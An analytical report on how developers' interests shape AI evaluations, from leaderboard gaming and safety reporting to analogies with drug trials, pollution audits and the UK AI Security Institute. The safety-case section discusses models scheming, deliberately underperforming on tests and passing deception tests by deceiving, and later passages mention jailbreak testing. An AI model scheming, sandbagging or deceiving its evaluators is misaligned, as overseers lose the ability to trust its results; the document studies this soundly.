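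Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, which adds that the rules did not forbid customised models. The score was genuine and Meta had labelled it, but a reader could easily have mistaken it for the product's score. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, The Decoder reported in January 2026. LeCun was leaving to found his own company, so he had less reason to protect Meta, but he was well placed to know.

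Three weeks after the launch, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went well beyond one model. They analysed records of 2 million Arena contests and found that some developers could test many variants privately and publish only the one they liked. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They could not see these variants' scores, so the count doesn't show how much either company gained.

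To estimate the gain, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the ranking, and they disclosed this in the paper.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is noise. This is correct, but it supports the criticism, because a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores benefits from that noise.

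LMArena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported inconsistent figures from their simulations, about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. By the arithmetic above, gaining 100 points from ten variants would require scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, but the margins of error in their own experiment were mostly around 20. LMArena says the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, and it estimates the true effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new users vote on the released model. An 11-point lead means winning about 52% of votes, which can still move a model up a place or two near the top of a crowded ranking.

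LMArena also defends choosing the best variant when the variants really differ, since customers then get a better model. It says that any developer may test as many variants as it likes, within the site's capacity, and that it publishes scores only for publicly available models. Willison was unconvinced by this last point, because a company can still enter dozens of models and quietly drop all but the winner. As a partial remedy, LMArena promised that if a developer has tested more than ten models in parallel, the winner's score will be marked "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes.

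### Omissions, wording and dates

Developers can also withhold facts that readers need to interpret the results. Staufer and colleagues propose that every evaluation come with an "audit card", a standard set of disclosures covering who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed the work. They scored 20 existing reports on each item, from 0 for no information to 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers had examined, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for selection and payment.

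Only three reports covered selection and payment, one from Cohere and two from Google. The reports by AISI, METR and Apollo Research scored zero on this item, so independent testers were no more open about it than companies. The scores measure only what the reports disclose, so a badly run evaluation could score well, and a report with no outside review would get full marks on that item for disclosing this.

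Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had funded it, but Epoch did not disclose this until December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote them had not known about its role. Epoch explained that its contract had kept it from disclosing the funding earlier, and conceded that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. It also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. The episode did not show that OpenAI broke this promise or that the score was wrong, but readers had no reason to ask about either until late December.

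*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compares, on a larger scale, what developers and outsiders report. It examines 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 183 post-release sources, mostly by third parties. It covers seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. Developers' reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outsiders covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously.

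The comparison somewhat favours the outsiders, because Reuel and colleagues found their papers by searching for each subject by name, so a paper found by searching for bias would naturally cover it. The comparison also leaves out dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, on which developers may report more. But developers interviewed for the study said they give disclosures on the subjects it covers low priority unless customers or regulators want them. Outsiders cannot fill all the gaps, since only the developer knows where its data came from or what its training cost.

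Vague wording can leave readers as uninformed as an omission would. Meta said of its Llama 3.1 model that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Uplift is the extra help a person gets from the model compared with other sources. Bowen and colleagues complain that Meta offered little beyond this statement. A reader can't tell how hard Meta looked or how much uplift it would have considered meaningful, and later discoveries couldn't easily prove the statement false.

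A report can also come too late to be useful. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) contrasts this with the company's earlier promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google pledged to publish reports, including tests for dangerous abilities, on all major releases that advanced the state of the art. It made similar commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google DeepMind replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

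Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16 and promised in it that a report on dangerous abilities was "coming soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". On April 28, Google released a 17-page version with specific test results and concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking, TIME reported. Google mentioned outside testers without naming them.

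That August, in a letter published by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google DeepMind then told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI and outside experts, including Apollo Research.

Whether Google broke a promise is debatable, because the pledges that Nolan and Kahn quote set no deadline and Google described the model as a preview. But Google announced at launch that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", and didn't publish its detailed results on dangerous abilities until a month later. OpenAI had done the same earlier in 2025, when it published the card for its Deep Research system weeks after the initial release.

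### An outside review of a safety case

A report can be complete and published on time and still draw a conclusion that its results don't support. This is easiest to see in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind published one in 2025, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. Its first premise is that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning enough understanding of itself and its surroundings to act on, to do such harm. Its second is that tests indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

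Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months checking this argument with methods from safety engineering (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" and had written elsewhere that society should decide what counts as severe. The reviewers thought that a company making the claim had to define the term, and settled on their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident. The case was also meant to cover "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether this meant one research team or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

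In the first step of the argument, Google DeepMind assumes that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from doing severe harm, so an AI under the same oversight would need the same skill. The reviewers found little evidence for this and offered two accidents as counterexamples, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

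The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss falls well short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents, so they don't directly show that a scheming model could do the same without anyone noticing. But they show that one change by someone with the right access can cause great damage before oversight catches it, which is enough to weaken the assumption.

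For the second step, the reviewers asked how strongly the test results support each claim. They judged the results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak evidence that it lacked the tested abilities in real use, where it might have more tools and context. Google DeepMind had also not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming. These limitations do not imply that any of the scores were wrong.

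The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they recommend to counter the developer's own bias. They judged the case by the standard for a decision to deploy, but they could not establish whether Google DeepMind had used it for such a decision or had meant it as research. If it was research, some of their criticism is too harsh.

Google DeepMind made the review possible by publishing its argument. It also released its tests for others to use, listed some weaknesses and clarified its main claim before the reviewers began. Barrett and colleagues call the safety case unusually explicit and regard its gaps as typical of the field. They also worry that criticism like theirs could discourage other companies from publishing. A developer that publishes no safety case gives reviewers none to criticize, so the absence of such criticism doesn't show that its record is better.

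Readers who can't spend four person-months checking a report can ask whether it would look the same if the model were unsafe. Meta's sentence about uplift fails this test, because a company that had barely looked for uplift could have written it. OpenAI's 92% for Astra passes, because a model without the ability could not have scored that high. Good results on tests for deception are harder to judge, because a sufficiently deceptive model would produce them too.

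Critics raised this problem in 2025 about the long alignment assessment in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic employees who had worked on it replied that they had also studied earlier snapshots of the model, and that a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some stage. They said their case for release rested on the model's inability to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, and that they had never offered the assessment as proof of safety. One of them said that feeling nervous after reading the card was reasonable. Another acknowledged that much of their confidence came from informal experiments that were hard to document, and suggested that neutral experts might one day read the internal records and say whether they agreed.

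## What have other industries learned about tests paid for by the seller?

Developers have published system cards for only a few years, and outsiders can rarely repeat the tests in them, so it is hard to measure how much a developer's interests affect its results. Drug makers and factory owners have paid for tests of their own products for much longer, and researchers have compared many of those tests with independent ones.

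### Drug trials

Manufacturers fund much of the research on drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, brings together 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded studies with studies funded in other ways. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

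Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies did, or about 14 more. An older edition of the review, summarised in AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, covered 48 papers and found a similar ratio of 1.24.

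Some of the surplus may not be bias. Nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random, and a company may prefer to pay for trials of products it already has good reason to think will work. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias, but they rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

They also checked whether the sponsored studies had more of the usual flaws, and found no difference in how researchers randomised patients, hid the allocation from those enrolling them, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment). A reader who graded each study with a standard checklist would therefore have rated the sponsored ones at least as highly, and would have missed whatever made their results more favourable.

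Such a checklist can miss the choice of comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most of the industry-funded ones compared a drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Researchers can run such a trial perfectly without learning whether a rival's drug works better. AI developers have the same freedom when they choose tests and baselines.

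The review also suggests that sponsored authors' conclusions can favor the product more than their data justify. Suppose a trial finds that a drug relieves pain slightly better than a placebo but causes more nausea. If the authors conclude that it is "an effective and well-tolerated option", a doctor who reads only the last lines of the abstract will think too well of the drug, even though every number in the paper may be right.

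Results and conclusions agreed 0.83 times as often in sponsored studies as in others. If they agreed in 90 of 100 independent studies, they would agree in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. The 0.83 figure comes from only six papers. The gap between 1.27 and 1.34 adds little evidence, because the two estimates come from different sets of papers and their margins of error overlap. Still, the lower agreement in sponsored studies gives readers of a system card a reason to trust the scores more than the summary that introduces them.

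The medical evidence is much less useful for judging claims about safety. Only four papers compared what sponsored and other studies reported about harms. Sponsored studies reported favourable findings on harms 1.37 times as often, but the confidence interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93, so they might report them about a third less often or almost three times as often. The firmest figure in the review is about whether a product works, which is closer to a developer's claim about a coding benchmark than to its assurance that a model is safe.

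### Pollution audits in Gujarat

When a company hires an outside auditor, readers may take the auditor's report for an independent view. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, to test how much such reports depend on who chooses and pays the auditor.

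Starting in 1996, Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured water and air pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and it could close plants or cut off their electricity.

Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often did not take all the readings they reported. Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

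The experiment covered 473 plants, and chance decided which half would move to a new arrangement:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
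- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked plants under the old arrangement, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with a second measurement in both groups. Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the re-checks found that only 41% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Auditors seem to have written down figures that would pass without attracting attention.

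Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the re-checks found it. The new arrangement cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported higher pollution where the plant had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come merely from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

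About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator imposed its most severe measures in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where a plant had reason to fear that the regulator would act on them.

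Because the reforms were introduced together, the experiment cannot show which one had the largest effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Some false reporting continued. In the reformed group, 39% of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of re-checks. Two years may be too short to show whether auditors and re-checkers would eventually collude.

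Gujarat kept much of the reform. 3ie (2019), which helped pay for the study, reports that the regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL, the research network the experimenters belong to, says in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software now picks the auditors, so officials have no say in who audits whom, and that plants still pay, but at a fixed price. Both organisations like to show that their work has influence, but false claims about published rules would be easy to expose.

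AI companies' dealings with outside testers partly resemble the old arrangement. A developer usually decides whom to admit, and Brundage and colleagues note that it typically uses a custom contract whose terms the public rarely sees. This does not mean that AI evaluators invent results, as Gujarat's auditors apparently did. Those auditors competed on price to produce a document that hardly anyone read, whereas METR or Apollo Research would lose much of its standing if someone exposed a false report. Duflo and colleagues expect concern for reputation to keep reports more reliable in markets with few auditors, but they add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to produce reliable reports without oversight.

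### Telling people about the conflict

Telling readers about a conflict of interest costs almost nothing, unlike reassigning auditors, which takes money and legal authority. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah write in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on such conflicts includes disclosure. But Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argue in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that disclosure can make matters worse.

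Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the details of the experiment. The 147 participants, all students, played either advisers or estimators. An adviser examined a jar of coins closely and suggested its value to an estimator, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The jars held $18.16 on average. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses. In one of the three groups, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Only one of these two groups of estimators was told this, in a note in large bold type directly under the advice.

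| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure more than doubled how much advisers inflated their private guesses. Cain suggests that advisers may feel free to exaggerate once they know estimators have been warned, and that they may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount the advice. Estimators did discount the advice more after the warning, but only by about $2.50, while the advice had risen by $4.

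The average guess after disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right only because the inflated advice happened to offset participants' tendency to undervalue the jars. Individual guesses were less accurate than without disclosure, so estimators earned less, although the drop in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Disclosure also increased exaggeration in a second experiment, which used house prices instead of coin jars. It had 261 participants, gave them better information, and kept the same pairs together for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict about $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict about $255,000.

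Later work narrows the finding. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, let investors decide whether to invest and let some of them pay to have an adviser punished for bad advice. In this setting, disclosure alone did not make advisers more biased, but it did not reduce bias enough either. Bias fell markedly when investors both knew about the conflict and could punish the adviser. Deck and Tracy add in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary where advisers have to compete for clients.

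Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the more encouraging experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to detect. In Church and Kuang's experiment, for instance, an adviser knew that any figure outside a certain range was wrong, and punishment was automatic once an investor asked for it. A doctor who takes a drug company's money can sincerely believe that its drug is best, and a patient usually cannot prove otherwise. Cain is defending his own earlier result, but the distinction is useful.

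Customers can punish a developer that oversells a product, much as investors could in Church and Kuang's experiment. But outsiders can seldom show that a developer played down the dangers of an unreleased model, let alone that it did so knowingly, so disclosing a financial interest is likely to do less good for claims about those dangers than for claims about products.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) found that people warned about biased advice discounted it more adequately when they saw it directly beside unbiased advice. Readers who learn that OpenAI paid for a benchmark still don't know how much to subtract from a score, but a second score from a tester with no stake in OpenAI gives them some idea.

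### A regulator that relied on the manufacturer

Williams and Scurrell cite aviation as an industry that requires independent safety certification instead of taking the manufacturer's word. The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX was less independent than that suggests. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has the legal power to ground unsafe aircraft, but it has long authorised manufacturers' employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. These employees outnumber the FAA's own staff and know the designs better.

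The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated the nose was too high. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn did not know the full extent of the change. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

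The FAA did not sell aircraft and would not have profited from approving a bad one, but it went wrong partly because it depended on Boeing to tell it what had changed. The disaster shows that a public body with strong legal powers can miss a danger when the company it oversees controls the information. One case cannot establish how often delegation fails, since the same practice also produced many aircraft with good safety records. Gujarat's regulator had a similar weakness. It could close a plant, but its review of audits was mostly a formality because it believed they were inaccurate.

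### Where the comparison breaks down

None of these figures carries over directly to AI. A drug maker nearly always wants its product to look effective, and a factory owner wants the factory's readings to look low. An AI developer may gain from either a frightening or a reassuring result, so a reader cannot use the ratio of 1.27 to correct a claim that a model is dangerous.

Drug companies must register many trials in advance, so outsiders can notice when a trial goes unreported or its main measure changes. AI testing has no general equivalent, so its results could be more biased. Registration does not prevent all bias, and AAFP warns that sponsored research may still be biased in its design, choice of subjects and analysis.

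Trials of similar treatments also often share a measure of success, such as survival after five years, whereas OpenAI had to invent both its virus-prediction task and the pass mark. A developer that sets its own measure has more room to favour itself, which again suggests a larger bias. Without a common measure, disagreement is also harder to interpret. In Gujarat, the re-checkers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same methods, so a large and consistent gap was strong evidence of false reporting. Irregular and OpenAI ran different tests on GPT-6 Astra, so the difference between their results is not strong evidence of false reporting.

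A company generally cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, whereas in Britain and the United States a developer can release an AI model without such approval. The AI developer therefore has less to gain from a flattering test than a drug company does, but it also risks less by publishing a misleading one. Gujarat's audits had legal force and were still badly wrong, partly because an honest report could do a plant so much harm.

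Repeating a drug trial requires patients and can take years, while anyone with an account can run a public benchmark on a released model within days. Exaggeration about released models should therefore be lower than the drug figures suggest. This check isn't available for tests of unreleased models or of versions without safeguards.

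## How does the UK AI Security Institute differ from a developer, and what does it depend on?

Gujarat's auditors reported more honestly once the plants they audited no longer chose them or negotiated their fees. British taxpayers, not AI developers, fund AISI, but developers still decide whether it may test a model before release. In September 2026 it emerged that the US government can also influence that decision.

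AISI doesn't sell models, so it doesn't gain or lose customers based on how well a model does. If it finds that a model can break into company networks, it doesn't have to build new safeguards or delay a launch, as a developer might. But it depends on developers for access to their models and on ministers for continued funding, and both may prefer some results to others.

### Money and staff

Published figures for AISI's budget range from about £60 million to £360 million, mostly because they cover different periods. In mid-2026 AISI's website listed its funding as £66 million per financial year. The government's 2025 spending plans gave it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That money was part of a £2 billion allocation for AI, which covers the four financial years from 2026-27 to 2029-30 according to Wired-Gov's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), so AISI's share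 averages £60 million a year. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of CAISI, the American counterpart, at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's, which also implies roughly £60 million for AISI.

*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, May 2026) gives the figure of £360 million. This must be a total for several years, though the article doesn't say which. In October the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't state a period either. If AISI spends the new money over the same four years as the £240 million, its budget will rise by half, to about £90 million a year. The £240 million and £120 million happen to add up to £360 million, but The New York Times published its figure five months before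 the increase.

AISI is well funded for a public body of its kind but has much less money than the companies it tests. Its yearly funding is £66 million, about as much as Anthropic made in sales every 12 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026. Staff below senior leadership can earn up to £145,000 a year, and The New York Times reports that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. People who give up that much money to look for catastrophic risks probably already took those risks seriously. The pay limit keeps out people who mainly want to get rich from AI, but it may also leave AISI with a staff more worried about AI than most experts are.

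Several of AISI's leaders used to work for the companies it now tests. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. An article from the think tank CEPA, by a policy fellow whose fellowship is named after Google, says such hiring has helped build the companies' trust in AISI. Former insiders also know where a model is likely to be weak, but they may share their old colleagues' assumptions about which dangers matter, and rules about shareholdings can't remove those assumptions.

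AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, is a technology investor who backed Anthropic early on. He sold his stake after joining AISI, to avoid a conflict of interest, and called the decision "expensive". By May 2026 Anthropic was expected to reach about 225 times its value at the start of 2023, though later share issues would have diluted his stake. The sale is better evidence of his independence than an entry in a register of interests would be, because he gave up a great deal of money, but it isn't evidence of anyone else's independence at AISI.

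Staff can also go back to industry, and some call their time at AISI a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Herbie Bradley, who helped set AISI up, is now founding an AI company in San Francisco. A tester who hopes to work for OpenAI might hesitate to embarrass it. But for testers who attack models, that hope may encourage harder testing, because quickly breaking OpenAI's safeguards gives the company a good reason to hire them. The prospect of a job in industry is a bigger concern with managers, who decide what to publish and how to word it.

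The British government relies on a small group of AI experts, and the same problem comes up outside AISI. In September 2026 Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, asked the government how it had decided that Matt Clifford could keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. Clifford had earlier advised the government on AI.

### Testing by invitation

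*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and that giving it this power would take legislation. AISI relies instead on voluntary agreements with developers.

In return, developers get free testing from AISI's experts, and government testers can draw on national security information that companies lack. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users get help with biological weapons. OpenAI fixed all of them before release, according to CEPA. A company would much rather learn of such problems privately from AISI than from the press after launch. It can also tell customers and regulators that a government body has examined its model.

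AISI depends on developers more than they depend on it. A developer that shuts AISI out loses some useful testing and perhaps some goodwill, but it can still sell its model in Britain. AISI loses the access that sets it apart from the many groups that test public products, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

Access to a model also doesn't give AISI full knowledge of it. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train leading models, whereas AISI advertises "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be partly right, since a company can explain its general methods without sharing its training data. Not knowing what was in that data affects how testers interpret a score. OpenAI knew what had gone into GPT-6 Astra, so it could warn that the model may have been trained on old Chrome flaws. AISI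 can reduce this problem by writing its own tests and keeping them secret, but it can't inspect the training data for similar material.

### Ministers with other plans for AI

AISI answers to ministers who also want AI companies to invest in Britain. In February 2025 the science and technology department (DSIT), which housed AISI at the time, used one press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, to announce both AISI's new name and an agreement with Anthropic to help grow the economy. A separate government unit had negotiated the agreement, according to Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic*, and the government planned more such deals with leading AI companies.

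According to the same release, AISI would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The minister, Peter Kyle, said AISI's work would not change. Still, if AISI has published nothing about a model's political or racial bias, that is not evidence that the model has none.

*Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, described AISI in June of that year as becoming an arm's-length body, which the government funds but does not run day to day. Thirteen months later a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and moved AISI closer to the centre of government. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for AISI, AI strategy and getting the civil service to use more AI, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). If AISI finds that a popular model leaks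 private data or exceeds its instructions, it may embarrass the department that is promoting AI in the civil service.

Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. AISI already competes for staff with employers that pay many times more, and losing staff could damage it as much as pressure from a minister.

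Ministers also have things to lose if they offend the companies. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI pulled out of a large British data centre project, citing regulation and energy costs, according to The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*. The October package that gave AISI its £120 million also included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will receive up to £200 million in credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for using their models. The maximum face value of the credits is higher than AISI's funding, though they probably cost the companies less than face value. The credits do not go to AISI, but they give the government another reason to keep both companies happy.

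None of this shows that a minister has softened an AISI finding. Ministers have a strong reason to want accurate warnings, because voters will blame them if an AI-assisted attack shuts down a public service. In late November 2026 an attack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools.

The industry seems comfortable with AISI. The trade body techUK asked the government to give AISI more money, and its *Budget Bytes* called the £120 million a "welcome win". This support is weak evidence of regulatory capture because it has several possible explanations. Companies may like AISI because it cannot stop them from releasing anything, but techUK's stated reason is that AISI brings Britain technical expertise and influence abroad, and a company that has taken care over its safeguards may want a credible outsider to confirm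 it.

### A motive to find danger

AISI could also be biased in the opposite direction, because Britain would have little need for an institute that studies AI's most serious risks if AI turned out to be harmless. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the £120 million to growing concern after security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Even honest staff who believe in the danger may look harder for it and stop looking once they find it.

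AISI's influence has grown as alarm about AI has grown. On November 30, 2026, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to control it, and cited a letter from AISI. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* explains that Burnham had asked AISI to publish the letter. He wants an international agreement on AI during Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, so a calmer letter would have been less useful to him. AISI is to publish details of new standards for the agreement.

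AISI does not appear to exaggerate whenever it can. The letter described its central judgement as "highly uncertain", which someone trying to frighten a prime minister would leave out. AISI has also published reassuring results. It reported in December 2025 that companies' safeguards were improving, although it could still get past all of them, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). In October 2026 it found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models was an effective safeguard, though further training might undo it. Its wrong prediction about Zero Energy underestimated AI, whereas an alarmist would more likely have overestimated it.

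The motive matters more for some statements than for others. AISI says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it gives developers the details, so a developer could easily say if a jailbreak did not work. But the finding doesn't help a reader choose between models, because every model tested has gaps. The time needed to break a model's safeguards is more informative, because a reader could compare it across models. AISI's testers needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in spring 2026.

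Nobody can check a forecast about future systems in this way, so the November letter deserves more caution than a report of a successful attack. OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement that same month, which supports one part of the letter, its warning that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models.

### Britain loses its early look

For most of 2026 AISI had better access to American models than any other foreign government body. In April it was the only one that Anthropic allowed to test the original Mythos model. In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was among a handful of organisations that had seen both Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the Trump administration was dictating which companies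 could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 for approved partners only and did not give it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and British officials worried about a wider turn to protectionism among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before.

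The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter that Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, sent to a parliamentary committee later that month. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI's "trusted relationships" still allowed it to test models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps". As far as anyone can tell, the letter was accurate, but it was also reassuring about AISI's own standing. AISI is not neutral on that subject, because Parliament might question the purpose of its funding if developers seemed able to stop working with it at will.

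On September 24 the news site Politico reported that the problem went beyond one model. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the US government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". AISI's early test of Astra fits this policy if American officials had finished with the model first.

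Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. The news came at a bad time for Burnham, who was in New York that week to propose that AISI take a leading role in making AI safe worldwide.

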